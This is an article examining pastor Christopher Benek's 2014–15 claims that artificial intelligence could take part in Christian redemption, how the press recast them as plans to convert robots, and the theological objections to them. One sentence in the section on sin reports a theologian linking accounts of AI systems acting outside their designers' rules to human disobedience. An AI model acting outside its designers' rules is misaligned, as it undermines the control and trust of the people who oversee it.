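# Christopher Benek's 2014–15 claims that artificial intelligence could share in Christian redemption

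## What Benek said in 2014 and 2015

Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor in Florida, became widely known in February 2015, when the technology site Gizmodo quoted him as saying that Christ's redemption extends to "all of creation, even AI". The year before, he had argued that machines more intelligent than people should also understand morality better. He returned to both ideas in print and on television in the first half of 2015.

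He was then an associate pastor, a minister who serves under a church's head pastor. Gizmodo reported in February 2015 that he worked at Providence Presbyterian Church, but by April a newspaper columnist placed him at First Presbyterian Church of Fort Lauderdale. He has master's degrees in divinity and theology. Gizmodo reported that they were from Princeton University, but the podcast page for *Ep 27* (Redding and Benek, 2017) lists Princeton Theological Seminary, a separate institution. According to HuffPost's *This Pastor Thinks Robot Preachers Could Be In Our Future*, he also has a Doctor of Ministry in theology and science from Pittsburgh Theological Seminary.

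Benek was also active in transhumanism, the movement to enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities through technology. Many transhumanists are atheists, and some hope to leave the human condition behind altogether. In *Why Christians Should Embrace Transhumanism*, Benek rejects that aim as self-glorifying and proposes a Christian version, in which believers use technology to heal the sick and better humanity as a whole. He helped to found the Christian Transhumanist Association for people who share that view. The association dates its beginnings to June 2013, when Micah Redding began collecting names, and says Benek joined the discussion on 29 March 2014. Tennessee recognised it on 15 May 2014, with Redding as executive director and Benek as chair, a post he kept until 2017. Benek remembers the start slightly differently. In his farewell, *Letter from Our Board Chair*,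 he recalls calling Redding to ask whether he would like to found the association with him. The association was tiny at first, and its first membership campaign, in February 2015, the month of the Gizmodo article, brought in about 14 people.

In Christian teaching, redemption is God's rescue, through Christ's life, death and resurrection, of what is fallen or broken. Many Christians think first of individual people and their sins, but Benek relies on a wider view, cosmic redemption, in which Christ's work renews all of creation. He also relies on the idea that Christ's followers help carry out that renewal. The association's early statement of purpose reads "Participating with God in the redemption, reconciliation, and renewal of the world", and Benek used the verb "participate" in most of what he wrote about AI. Participating in this sense means helping with God's work, for instance by curing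 a disease, and does not settle whether the helper is also saved.

Benek was answering warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In December 2014 Hawking, a physicist, told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency AFP, give his reason, which was that such a system would start to redesign itself faster and faster. They also found experts divided. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually and saw "significant existential risks", while Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no evidence for it. Musk, the head of SpaceX, had compared the development of AI to "summoning the demon". In January 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open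 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, much milder than either man's remarks, called the potential benefits huge and asked for research on how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

### The 2014 reply to Hawking

Benek's first known statement on the subject is a blog post answering Hawking. The original post has not been found, so the quotations here are secondhand. International Business Times, which attributes it to "a blogpost last year", quotes Benek's complaint that Hawking "isn't considering one very important aspect of humanity that will affect AIs", namely religion. Benek wrote that most people regard themselves as spiritual beings and that Hawking was ignoring "how that belief has positively affected the world". He ended by asking who could rule out that AIs might one day "even lead humans to new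 levels of holiness".

The article is undated, but it quotes the Gizmodo interview of February 2015, and TimesLIVE (2015), a South African news site, cited it on 17 February. "Last year" therefore means 2014. If Benek was responding to the BBC interview in particular, he wrote in December.

Giulio Prisco, a futurist and friend of Benek's, copied a longer passage by Benek from the Daily Mail into *Religion in the Time of Superintelligence* on 8 February 2015 (Prisco, 2015). He does not say where the newspaper found it. The passage very probably comes from the same post, because its last sentence is the question about holiness, word for word. Benek begins, "I don't think we should assume AIs will be worse than us". He argues that if they are more intelligent, "they should have a better understanding of morals and ethics than us", along with the understanding to act on it, and that they could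 then perhaps eradicate "major issues like poverty, war, famine and disease".

What the post contributed was the prediction about goodness. Neither quoted passage mentions Christ or redemption.

### The Gizmodo interview

The subject of redemption first came up in an article by Zoltan Istvan, a novelist and the founder of the Transhumanist Party, a small American political party. Gizmodo published the article on 4 February 2015, and a blog reposted the opening that day under its headline, *When Superintelligent AI Arrives, Will Religions Try to Convert It?* (2015). The piece is an essay that quotes several people, though it is often called an interview with Benek. His part is seven sentences, about eighty words.

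Benek said, "I don't see Christ's redemption limited to human beings" and "It's redemption to all of creation, even AI." These statements describe cosmic redemption and include AI in it without conditions. If redemption reaches all of creation, it reaches a thinking machine on the same basis as a river or a simple machine. Benek does not say here that AI sins or that an individual machine could be saved.

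In the next sentence, Benek does add a condition, saying that if "AI is autonomous", people should "encourage it to participate in Christ's redemptive purposes in the world". (Gizmodo printed "we have should encourage", an obvious slip.) In the previous remark, AI is among the things that Christ redeems, but here it is a helper in that work. This explains why autonomy matters, since it makes little sense to encourage something that only follows its program. Benek does not tell Gizmodo what he means by "autonomous".

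The remaining four sentences come much later in the article. "The Holy Spirit can work though [sic] AI; it can work through anything", says Benek. In Christian belief, the Holy Spirit is God present and active in the world. The second half of Benek's sentence makes the first much less novel, since a being that can work through anything can work through a machine. He then supposes that there may one day be churches that "promote religious AI", and adds that AI "can help spread the word of God". The last sentence is the boldest of the four but also the most hedged: "In fact, AI might help us understand God better."

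The rest comes from Istvan or other people. Istvan brings up Christianity's mandate to win over nonbelievers, wonders "whether AI has any sins" and whether it "can and should be saved at all", and asks if it has a soul. The most direct statement about saving machines comes from Prisco, who told Istvan that if humans can be saved, then "thinking and feeling AIs" can be too. The picture of America as "a nation filled with robot pastors" is Istvan's guess at what would follow "if Benek is right".

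The headline is about conversion, but the article comes close to presenting Benek as opposed to it. Istvan suggests that a superintelligence might have more to teach people about spirituality than they could teach it, and that "Rather than converting it, we might just want to stand back and listen." He then writes that "Benek agrees with this", though through "his own metaphysical lenses". The four sentences about the Holy Spirit, the churches and the understanding of God follow. Benek does not use the word "convert" in any of the seven sentences.

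He also does not say that AI will be good. A news story that February included both ideas by combining a new interview with a post from the previous year.

### The essays and interviews of 2015

Many Christians then asked Benek whether he really thought he could save robots or convert computers. He replied in *All Christians Believe in Artificial Intelligence* (Benek, 2015), which added a definition of AI as "an autonomous creature that has self-awareness", able to reason, plan and learn, and also to feel love, sadness, compassion and joy. Siri and robot vacuum cleaners do not qualify. The title reflects his view that people are themselves an artificial intelligence, because God made them. His closing question is about participation rather than saving or converting. He asks whether an AI "very much like us but exponentially more intelligent" could participate in Christ's redemptive purposes,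 and answers "Absolutely."

Benek wrote the essay between 4 February and the end of April 2015, though the surviving copy is a repost of 18 June on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. The earlier date follows from the essay itself, in which Benek answers questions about "that quote" and ends by repeating, almost word for word, his remark to Gizmodo about redemption and human beings. The later date comes from *Can Androids Pray for Digital Salvation?*, in which the newspaper columnist Clarence Page quotes the essay at length as "a recent online essay". In the full column, as West Hawaii Today ran it, Page calls the film *Ex Machina* new and lists *Avengers: Age of Ultron* as still to come. The two films opened in American cinemas on 10 April and 1 May, so Page was writing between those dates.

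In the same weeks, Benek appeared on the satirical programme *The Daily Show*, in a segment by correspondent Jordan Klepper on the future of Christianity. The segment dealt mostly with Carl Lentz, the fashionable pastor of Hillsong Church in New York, and presented Benek as the man who expected robots to have a place in that future. It aired on Wednesday, 15 April 2015. Gorenstein (2015), in *"The Daily Show" skewers hipster Christians in pitch-perfect correspondent segment*, wrote on 16 April that it was shown "last night", and TheBlaze's *Here's What Happened When a Supposedly Atheist 'Daily Show' Correspondent Sat Down* (2015), published on 17 April, says "Wednesday night". HuffPost dates the broadcast to 15 March, which cannot be right, since that was a Sunday and the show ran on weekdays.

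Benek told Klepper that anyone able to process all the information on Earth at once "could write a pretty good sermon", and that the hope was for "beings who essentially lead us to a new path of holiness". The robot preacher had been Istvan's image until Benek took it up here. After the broadcast, he developed the idea for HuffPost, saying that a machine might combine the delivery of Billy Graham or Martin Luther King with "the compassion of Mother Teresa" and meet needs that human pastors often cannot. HuffPost also reports that he expected such preachers to work naturally for peace and justice because they would be more intelligent than people. He did not think this threatened human dignity. "We're special to God because we're loved", he said, and greater intelligence elsewhere would not change that.

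The last text, The Christian Post's *Artificial Intelligence Will One Day Lead People to New Levels of Holiness*, is the hardest to date. In this essay Benek predicts outright what he had posed as a question in 2014. It is also the first text in which he, rather than the press, joins his two ideas, saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see the pointlessness of war and choose to take part in Christ's redemptive purposes. The essay mentions Hawking's and Musk's "well-documented concerns", which suggests late 2014 at the earliest. The Christian Post's *Christopher Benek* page lists ten of his articles, apparently newest first, from a piece on the 2017 film *Wonder Woman* back past one on the December 2015 gene-editing summit in Washington. The holiness essay is not among them, so it is probably older than all ten. That leaves a window of about a year, most of it in 2015.

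In the same essay, Benek distinguishes strong AI from weak AI. He defines strong AI as "sentient, autonomous and actually far more intelligent than us", whereas Istvan had used the term for intelligence alone. Weak AI is not autonomous and does what its programmers make it do. Benek allows that Hawking and Musk may be right to fear weak AI, because a machine "programmed to maintain unholy intentions" could be dangerous, and he asks for global covenants to restrain such machines. This does not address Hawking's concern. Hawking had told the BBC that the primitive forms of AI already in use were "very useful". He feared full AI that improves itself without human help, which is much closer to the strong AI that Benek proposes to welcome.

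### Whether morality was a condition

Benek does not say in any of these texts that an AI must be good to take part in redemption. He names one condition to Gizmodo, autonomy. He adds self-awareness and feelings, including love and compassion, in the "All Christians" essay. Those two feelings are the closest he comes in these years to a moral requirement, though not very close, since human beings have them and still behave badly. He says in the Christian Post that the being must be autonomous, sentient and "at least as intelligent as we are", and if it is, he sees "no reason to think" that it could not take part.

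Benek predicts that AI will be good. In the 2014 post he expects greater intelligence to lead to better morals, and in the Christian Post essay he expects strong AI to decide against war for itself. He considers bad intentions only in weak AI, where he blames the people who programmed it. He never says what should happen if an autonomous, feeling and very intelligent AI turned out to be wicked.

In *AI god*, a September 2017 Guardian article on AI and religion, Benek again holds that AI can participate in redemption. He says the way to bring this about is for people to ensure that AI has Christian values, which is closer to a moral condition.

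## How the press reported the claims

The word "convert" entered the story through the headline of Istvan's Gizmodo article, "When Superintelligent AI Arrives, Will Religions Try to Convert It?" The question concerned religions in general and machines that did not yet exist. Within two weeks, other outlets had recast it as a plan and attributed it to Benek.

### From a question to a plan

Raw Story, an American news site, covered the article the same week. Its headline began with Istvan's phrase about a nation of robot pastors, followed by "Evangelists plan to convert atheist computers to Christianity". The story opened with unnamed "Christian evangelists", then reported that "several pastors and theologians" had told Istvan there was no reason Jesus could not save a computer.

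Only Benek and Giulio Prisco gave Istvan statements for the article. The "no reason" line came from Prisco, who runs an online group called the Turing Church and thought it "highly unlikely" that a superhuman AI would take up traditional religion. Istvan also quoted published work by two Christian writers, neither of whom proposed converting AI. Jason Summers, a scientist, explained why Christians often reject strong AI, and James McGrath, a New Testament scholar, worried that androids might try to enforce biblical law to the letter. Raw Story referred to several pastors, but Istvan's article had only one, Benek. Raw Story also added the claim that AI would start out as atheist, which nobody in Istvan's article said.

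Raw Story also left out Benek's sentence about redemption "to all of creation, even AI", so readers were unlikely to see that he was talking about cosmic redemption.

The Daily Mail's version, published by 8 February, stayed closer to the original. According to Prisco, who copied down the headline, the paper asked "Will religions try to convert artificial intelligence?" and quoted a reverend as saying that Christ's redemption "is not limited to humans". This tidied Benek's words without changing their meaning. In the article, the Mail wrote that Benek believed religions "may help AI live alongside mankind". He had said nothing like that to Gizmodo, but it is a fair interpretation of his 2014 post, where he wrote that religion would affect AIs.

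International Business Times attributed a plan to Benek in its headline but only an opinion in its text. The headline, as quoted in *How about Saint R2D2 or Pope C3PO* on the political blog Daily Kos, was "Florida pastor plans to convert robots to Christianity". The text said that a reverend thought AI and "autonomous robots" should be "encouraged to become religious". It also left out Benek's condition, "If AI is autonomous", so a reader could suppose that such robots were already in use.

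On 17 February, TimesLIVE, crediting International Business Times, reported that Benek "wants to convert Artificial Intelligence and autonomous robots to Christianity". This turned his claim about what people should do if a certain kind of being ever existed into something he wanted to do now. Both outlets quoted his conditional sentence in full a few lines later, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch.

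Many readers seem to have responded to the headline. The Daily Kos writer asked whether baptism would "mess with their circuit boards" and whether unconverted AIs faced "eternal melting in hell". Later in February, itwbennett, a contributor to the technology forum Slashdot, summarized the claim more carefully in *Machine Intelligence and Religion*, writing that Christians should seek to convert AIs "if and when they become autonomous". This summary restored the condition about autonomy and no longer described a plan, but it kept the word "convert" and added that the idea assumed robots were "born atheists". One commenter asked where that assumption had come from, since the pastor would presumably want to convert Muslim and Hindu machines as well. Others argued about souls, which Benek had not mentioned to Gizmodo. One wrote, "How can you save a soul that doesn't exist?", and another compared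 the project to baptizing a dog or a tree.

### How the quotations travelled

Two journalists are very unlikely to independently make Gizmodo's misprint, "we have should encourage it", so any outlet that printed it had copied Gizmodo, directly or indirectly. Its absence is weaker evidence that an outlet did not copy, because any editor would delete the stray "have". Raw Story corrected this misprint but kept another that points to its source, "The Holy Spirit can work though AI".

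Breitbart, a conservative American news site, reported the story in May 2015, three months after the interview. The Patheos blog post *So should we baptize machines?* reproduces the opening of the article, in which Thomas D. Williams wrote that it "may be time to think about baptizing the Terminator, according to" Benek. Baptism, the rite by which a person enters the church, was a more vivid way of saying "convert", and Benek's quoted words do not mention it either. Williams then repeated the February quotations, including the misprint, and introduced them with "he asserts", as if Benek had just spoken. He did give Benek's newer job, at First Presbyterian Church in Fort Lauderdale. But he also wrote that Benek believed religion "may help artificial intelligence live alongside human beings", which is the Daily Mail's sentence with a few words changed, so he was probably working from the Mail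 or a copy of it. He then objected to Benek's view on theological grounds.

*Will artificial intelligence be religious?* (2015), an unsigned news article that a blog reposted on 7 August, repeats the misprint and the Mail's sentence about living alongside mankind. It also calls Benek "an associate Pastor of Providence at the Presbyterian Church in Florida", a scrambled version of Gizmodo's description, which the Mail had used in February. The headline now credits "researchers" with the idea of converting robots. The people quoted include the president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association and a comedian.

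| Outlet | Date | "we have should encourage" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gizmodo | 4 February 2015 | original |
| Raw Story | same week | corrected |
| Daily Mail | by 8 February | kept |
| Prisco | 8 February | kept |
| International Business Times | by 17 February | corrected |
| TimesLIVE | 17 February | corrected |
| Breitbart | May | kept |
| *Will artificial intelligence be religious?* | by 7 August | kept |

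International Business Times supplemented the Gizmodo interview with Benek's 2014 blog post, which it correctly labelled "a blogpost last year". But the order of the article is misleading. It first reports that Hawking and Musk signed an open letter in January 2015, then quotes Benek's remark that "Hawking's concerns sound scary on the surface". The remark looks like a reply to the letter, but Benek wrote it before the letter existed. A photo caption also turned his question about holiness into an assertion, reading "Reverend Benek claims AIs could 'lead humans to new levels of holiness'".

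TimesLIVE then removed the label. After describing the January letter, it wrote that Benek "sees the issue differently" and quoted the question about holiness with only "Benek said". The August article has a similar fault. It introduces the passage about morals and ethics with "Writing on his blog, Reverend Benek added", which confirms that the passage came from his blog but wrongly suggests that he wrote the post after the interview.

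Press reports combined Benek's post and interview into a better story, in which a pastor wanted to convert robots that would then lead people to holiness. Benek had made the two claims months apart and for different reasons. He does not say in either the post or the interview that an AI must become Christian to be good.

### Errors about Benek himself

Other writers repeated Gizmodo's biographical details along with its quotations. Prisco repeated "Princeton University", almost certainly an error for Princeton Theological Seminary. In 2019, *Can AI be redeemed?*, in the Australian church magazine *Insights*, named the seminary correctly but still listed Benek at "Providence Presbyterian Church in Florida", four years after Clarence Page's column had placed him in Fort Lauderdale.

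Gizmodo may have been wrong about the location of Benek's church. The records of PC(USA), a Presbyterian denomination, list a Providence church on Hilton Head Island in South Carolina but do not mention Benek, and there could have been a church of the same name in Florida. But he was in Fort Lauderdale by April 2015, so Istvan may have combined the name of Benek's old church with the state he had moved to.

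Insights also changed the quotation slightly, to "redemption of all of creation", and named only Benek as an example of what "other theological scholars" thought. Four years earlier, Raw Story had likewise attributed his view to more than one person.

### The Daily Show

In the television segment of 15 April, Jordan Klepper joked repeatedly that Jesus needed "a reboot" and spent most of the time testing whether the Hillsong pastor Carl Lentz could provide one. Little of the segment concerned conversion. Klepper listed Lentz's qualifications, including skinny jeans and playing the video game *Grand Theft Auto* "in gore mode", and noted that he had both believers and "Beliebers", the fans of his friend Justin Bieber. Asked to describe a Hillsong service in four words, Lentz said "Super, super, super dope". More seriously, he said that Jesus needed no reboot because "hip stuff goes out of style".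 Klepper replied that Lentz was "still wearing Fonzie's jacket", a reference to the leather-jacketed character in the 1970s comedy *Happy Days*.

The programme presented Benek as the other possible future of the church. The setting made robots look like another fashion, a step beyond skinny jeans, and drew attention to what machines might do in church. In the remarks HuffPost quotes from the programme, he talks about sermons and holiness but not redemption. Other coverage shows that his part was small. TheBlaze gave him one sentence at the end of a story about Lentz, and Gorenstein, writing for Salon, left him out.

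Benek seems to have taken the comedy well. In his "All Christians" essay, just after saying that human beings are artificial intelligence, he invites the reader to "insert a late night comedy joke here".

### More sympathetic coverage

HuffPost's article also started with a joke, about the Preacherbot from the cartoon *Futurama*, but the writer then asked Benek for his reasons. Benek said that if God made humans in his own image, "it would make sense" that they too could make something autonomous. He also made a practical argument that the February stories left out. Churches that ignored technology, he said, would "isolate themselves and their congregants from what's going on in society". He added that Christ calls Christians to be involved in society. Even this friendly piece exaggerated his certainty. It introduced robot preachers as "an undeniable reality" for Benek, "or at least they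 will be in the near future", though most of his quoted remarks are about what such a machine could or would do.

Clarence Page's column, which West Hawaii Today ran in full, is the only newspaper piece of the period known to quote the "All Christians" essay. Page read Benek's own explanation of what he meant and reported its most important point, that the AI in question would be self-aware and capable of love and compassion. He turned Benek's question about whether such a being could participate in redemption into a statement, which was fair because Benek answers the question with "Absolutely".

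Page opens by assuring readers that he is not making this up, and he jokes about robots from rival denominations quarrelling. He worries that they could make the world worse. By the end he decides that Benek's ideas do not sound "so nutty after all", and he credits Benek with raising the important question of who will correct a supercomputer that has gone morally astray.

The question is a good one, but it is Page's, not Benek's. Benek expected a superintelligent machine to understand morality better than people do, so it would more likely be correcting them. Page, though a sympathetic and careful reader, also uses the language of the headlines when he describes the proposal as "bringing salvation to robots". In the essay Page had just quoted, Benek asks about participation.

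### What the coverage got right

Prisco was the first to complain, writing on 8 February that the media had "echoed" Benek's statements "with sensationalist headlines". He gave Raw Story's and the Daily Mail's as examples. He was hardly neutral, since he called Benek "our friend" and, according to the Christian Transhumanist Association, had helped to publicise the call for its formation in 2013. His complaint is justified against Raw Story but harder to sustain against the Daily Mail, whose headline repeated a question that Gizmodo had already asked. Prisco did not criticise Gizmodo, which had quoted him at length.

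His own account was not entirely accurate either. He printed all seven of Benek's sentences as one continuous speech, though Gizmodo had spread them through a long article. He also summarised them as meaning that redemption "includes all sentience", but Benek had said all of creation, which includes much that is not sentient.

In the "All Christians" essay, Benek set out to answer whether he could "save robots" or "convert computers". These questions are much closer to the headlines than to anything he had said, but he did not reject the words "save" or "convert". He told his questioners that he would have to "back up a bit first", and then answered his own question about participation instead. He did not say directly in the essay whether he hoped to convert machines.

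"Convert" was also a reasonable guess at what he meant. He had told Gizmodo that people should encourage AI to join in Christ's work, and that there might one day be churches to promote "religious AI". It is hard to see how anyone could do that without inviting the machine to share the faith. The press invented the "plans" and "wants", and the suggestion that suitable machines already existed.

The press had better support for its reports on redemption itself, since Benek did say that it extends to AI. The Gizmodo interview left open whether an individual machine could be saved, but he later addressed this in *Hey Siri, did Jesus come to save the robots too?*, an article on the Australian Christian news site Eternity News. If people could create strong AI that was indistinguishable from humanity, he said, it would make sense that "saving grace would be extended to them/us as well". So the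 people who asked about saving robots had understood the direction of his thinking, although in his theology God would do the saving.

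## Whether redemption can include AI

Benek's fullest case for including AI is in the "All Christians" essay, where his reasoning has six steps:

1. AI, as he defines it, is a self-aware being, in effect a more intelligent version of humanity, though for now a more crudely built one.
2. God existed first and made human beings, so humans are themselves artificial intelligence.
3. Humans, made in God's image, are co-creators. They order matter as God did, though usually less impressively, so it is natural for them to make autonomous beings.
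4. Christ's rescue mission is for all of creation, which God will renew and not destroy. Even family pets that have died will live again.
5. Christ invites his followers to help, improving the world little by little until he perfects it.
6. An AI that resembled people but was far more intelligent could help too.

"And this is why", he concludes, he does not see redemption as limited to human beings.

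Calling humans artificial intelligence answers the worry that God could have no interest in a manufactured being. Benek put the point more clearly at a conference at Samford University, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *The redemption of artificial intelligence*. In that version, God is the only intelligence that nobody made. God made humans and intends to redeem them, so God already intends to redeem one kind of artificial intelligence, and it would be arbitrary to exclude another kind merely for being artificial. This is a good argument against excluding AI because it was made, but it does not address other reasons for exclusion, such as that a machine has no soul or no sins.

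Benek's comparison also assumes that God made human beings, which not every believer accepts in the sense he needs. The Mormon Transhumanist Association article tests the argument against three Mormon accounts of where souls come from. In the most widely accepted account, heavenly parents begot human spirits, and the writer quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that "What God begets is God." Humans would then be the same kind of being as God, with nothing artificial about them. In another, human persons have always existed, so nobody made them. The comparison fits best with the least common account, where persons emerge from matter that God organises. It partly works in all three if intelligence depends on the body and God helps to organise it, but the writer finds it weaker in each than in traditional Christianity. The writer still thinks God can redeem AI, for the simpler reason that everything in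 existence is open to redemption.

Benek later gave up the word "artificial". In a keynote talk to the same association, he called humanity God's "alternative intelligence" and said he didn't think his cat was artificial either. He also described all matter as "divine technology". That view supports the step about co-creators, because people who build a computer are only rearranging what God has already made, but it gives the computer no better claim on God than anything else made of matter.

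### Being redeemed and helping to redeem

The essay's conclusion does not follow from its last step. If Christ's rescue extends to pets, then redemption already extends beyond humans, and Benek does not need AI to prove it. The fact that an AI can help also does not show that God will redeem it. Benek gives conquering disease as an example of redemption, and vaccines help to do that, but it does not follow that God will redeem vaccines.

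Benek conflates the claim that God would redeem AI with the claim that AI could help God redeem the world, though each needs its own argument.

The claim that God would redeem AI has good biblical support if it means that AI would be redeemed as part of creation in general. Paul's letter to the Colossians describes God reconciling "all things, whether on earth or in heaven" through Christ, and in Romans the whole creation groans as it waits for freedom from corruption. In *What Is the Afterlife Like for Robots?*, an article about robots generally in the journal *Zygon*, Tretter (2024) argues that Christians who hope for the completion of all creation cannot consistently leave robots out. He first considers what robots can do, but finds that theologians disagree about which abilities count and whether robots could have them. He also considers whether robots might be spiritual, but a robot's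 ability to imagine an afterlife would not show that there is one. The argument from all creation avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on robots' abilities.

For the same reason, it cannot show that God would save an AI as God saves a person. Tretter's definition of a robot includes a factory arm that performs a single task, and cosmic redemption would cover Benek's toaster as well. Tretter uses "afterlife" for a state in which each part of creation can fulfil its purpose unhindered, and sets aside the "salvation" of robots as a different question. One of his examples is "Zima Blue", an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a celebrated robot artist sheds its self-awareness and goes back to being the pool-cleaning machine it once was. That may be fulfilment for a pool cleaner, but few Christians would call it salvation, because the self-aware artist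 no longer exists.

Benek says that pets "conquer death", but he does not suggest that they need forgiveness or faith.

He went further in 2017, when he told Eternity News that "saving grace" would extend to strong AI. (The article is undated, but it describes the AI researchers' 2015 warning about autonomous weapons as two years old.) Benek presents this as a consequence of the renewal of all creation, but it also requires the premise that God treats similar beings alike. Otherwise the AI might receive only what the pets receive. He seems to hold this premise, since he limits the claim to AI "indistinguishable from current or future forms of humanity" and refers to the beings as "them/us". The word "future" matters because a machine "exponentially more intelligent" than people would be easy to tell apart from anyone now alive, but Benek is a transhumanist and expects humanity to change.

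The other claim, that AI could take part in redeeming the world, requires the AI to be an agent. Benek obscures this in his essay by moving from whether an AI could "participate in Christ's redemptive purposes" to whether AIs could "help to make the world a better place", which ordinary machines already do. He described a stricter kind of participation to Eternity News, saying that AIs could take part "by loving God, loving people, or by living out Christ's great commission", the instruction to make disciples of all nations. A being without a will of its own could do none of these things, which is why he makes autonomy a condition. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told the same publication that machines would probably become much smarter than humans but would "have no desires of their own". If Walsh is right, an AI could help with redemption only as a tool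 that someone else uses.

### Sin, the incarnation and the creed

Breitbart writer Thomas D. Williams answered Benek directly with three objections to the idea that Christ saves machines. Gene Veith endorsed them in a Patheos post.

Williams starts from original sin, the fallen condition that Christians believe all people inherit. Machines have not inherited it, so he asks, "Why would Jesus die for an innocent machine in no need of saving?" Veith adds that people who fear an AI apocalypse may be projecting human sinfulness onto inanimate objects.

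One reply comes from the passage in Romans, where Paul writes that creation was subjected to futility "not willingly", so something can need redemption without having done wrong. Rutledge (2019) argues in *Tempering the Cosmic Scope Problem in Christian Soteriology* that a person is corrupt through moral guilt, while the rest of creation is corrupt only in lacking the order it needs to flourish, and is redeemed when that order is restored. An innocent machine could need such restoration as much as a polluted river does. But Williams asks why Christ would *die* for a machine, and a machine that needs only repair does not seem to need forgiveness.

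But the AI Benek describes is autonomous, and an autonomous being could do wrong on its own account. Some theologians no longer assume that machines are innocent. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports that Samuel, speaking in October 2026, linked accounts of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules to the biblical story of human disobedience. Vijayesh Lal of the Evangelical Fellowship of India, who gave the opening remarks at the same event, had recently written an article on how AI has incorporated sin. Their comparisons weaken Williams's premise, although neither man was arguing that Christ saves machines.

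His objection from the incarnation, God's becoming human in Christ, is harder to answer. Christians believe that Christ had to be human to sacrifice himself in the place of other humans. Gregory of Nazianzus, a fourth-century bishop, stated the underlying principle as "that which He has not assumed He has not healed", where "assumed" means "taken on". Christ took on human nature, not that of a machine, so by Gregory's principle he seems not to have healed machines.

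Rutledge accepts the principle and tries to reconcile it with the promises to all creation. The paper's hard case is intelligent aliens, but AI raises much the same problem. Sjoerd Bonting, a biochemist and theologian, points out that Christ's body contained the same chemical elements as the rest of the universe. He proposes that Christ may therefore have taken on "stardust" and redeemed everything made of it, which would include computers. Rutledge replies that Gregory's principle makes taking on a nature necessary for healing it, while Bonting's argument requires it to be sufficient. Christ also took on the property of having two hands, which did not need redeeming, and there is no reason to think that carbon atoms need redeeming as human nature does.

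Rutledge instead distinguishes "fundamental" redemption, which belongs only to humankind, from "derivative" redemption, which belongs to anything that human wrongdoing has harmed. On this account, God appointed humans to govern creation, but they governed it badly, and both humans and creation suffered. Christ took on human nature, cleansed it of original sin and offered a sacrifice that people could accept. Those who accept it can return to their original job and repair the damage. Rutledge claims only that, for all anyone knows, this account is true.

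The story partly supports Benek, since an AI could benefit from redemption if redeemed people put it right. But the people are the ones helping, and Rutledge suggests that their help may work only because Christ redeemed them first. Benek argues the reverse, that an AI has a place in redemption because it can help.

An AI that had done wrong by its own choice would need more than derivative redemption, as would aliens that had their own fall. One solution, which Rutledge constructs from the theologian Oliver Crisp's work, is to count the aliens as human. If being human means being a certain kind of soul, the body's material does not matter. Benek's "them/us" suggests a similar view, though he does not say that an AI would have a human soul. Rutledge objects that God could then have saved humanity by taking on a soul without a body, which is hard to reconcile with Christian belief about Jesus.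 He instead defends hylemorphic animalism, the view that a human being is a living animal composed of body and soul together. It is hard to see how a computer could be human on that view.

Williams makes a weaker argument from the Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of belief that many churches still recite. It reads "For us men and for our salvation he came down from heaven", and he says that "us men" means humanity and was never intended to include other species, let alone machines. (Veith repeats the point but names the Athanasian Creed by mistake.) Williams is surely right about the phrase, but the creed can give one reason for Christ's coming without ruling out benefits to anything else, and the passage in Colossians refers to "all things". Rutledge, however, reads "all things" as every kind of thing, not every individual, so even this passage would not guarantee the salvation of any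 particular machine.

### Souls and the image of God

Other Christians hold that machines lack something only humans have, usually a soul or the image of God. Benek does not mention souls in the essay, although the feelings he attributes to AI imply that it would be conscious.

Hoskins (2016), in *Digital Souls*, explains why Christians disagree about whether redemption can include AI. He mentions Benek only in passing, as an unnamed Florida pastor "planning to share the gospel with the robots", citing the International Business Times headline. Hoskins separates intelligence from consciousness, since a computer could calculate without limit and still experience nothing. Christians who think consciousness arises from the workings of the brain can allow that a suitable machine might have it too. Those who think consciousness belongs to a soul, which only God can give, have more reason to doubt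 that.

Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, had already replied to the second group in 1950. He wrote that God is free to give a soul to an elephant, and so presumably to a machine, and that the machine's builders would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have a child. Turing was an atheist and was answering believers on their own terms. Hoskins answers that many Christians think parents pass on souls along with bodies, and a machine has no human ancestors to inherit one from. But that describes how souls normally arise, while Turing's argument was about what God is able to do. A God who can do anything could presumably make an exception, though this doesn't show that God would.

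Samuel's position in 2026 is more sweeping. According to Christian Daily International, he thinks AI processes information and cannot become conscious in the way humans are. If he is right, the being in Benek's essay will never exist. Benek's conditional claims about it could still be true, but they would never apply to anything.

Objections based on the image of God are often as much about human status as about salvation. *ERLC’s AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) reports that the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" on 11 April 2019, and that nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed it. Insights magazine quotes the statement's denial that people should assign technology any level of "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency", then presents Benek as an example of the opposite view.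 The two views conflict over whether AI can participate in redemption, since a machine without moral agency cannot love God or make disciples. But they need not conflict over the renewal of all creation, which could include machines without agency.

Russell Moore, who was president of the body that issued the statement, begins *What must AI do to be saved?* (2025) with an almost identical question, though he does not discuss Benek. Nearly twenty years earlier, he had asked his ethics students to imagine Aiden, a manufactured boy with cloned human body parts and an AI mind, who wants to repent and follow Jesus. The students had to decide whether a pastor should tell Aiden how to be saved. Moore does not answer the question himself. He was interested in how the students reasoned.

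Moore does reject the common idea that the image of God is some human ability. He rules out intelligence because the Bible calls the serpent in Eden crafty, and moral responsibility because other beings, such as angels, have it too. He says that the New Testament defines the image as a person, Jesus, who joined humanity "in flesh and blood". This makes the question about AI harder to answer either way, because intelligence would not qualify an AI for redemption and failing at some task would not exclude it. The answer would depend instead on the AI's relation to a Christ who had a human body, which is close to Williams's point about the incarnation, so Aiden, with his cloned body, would have a better claim than a computer.

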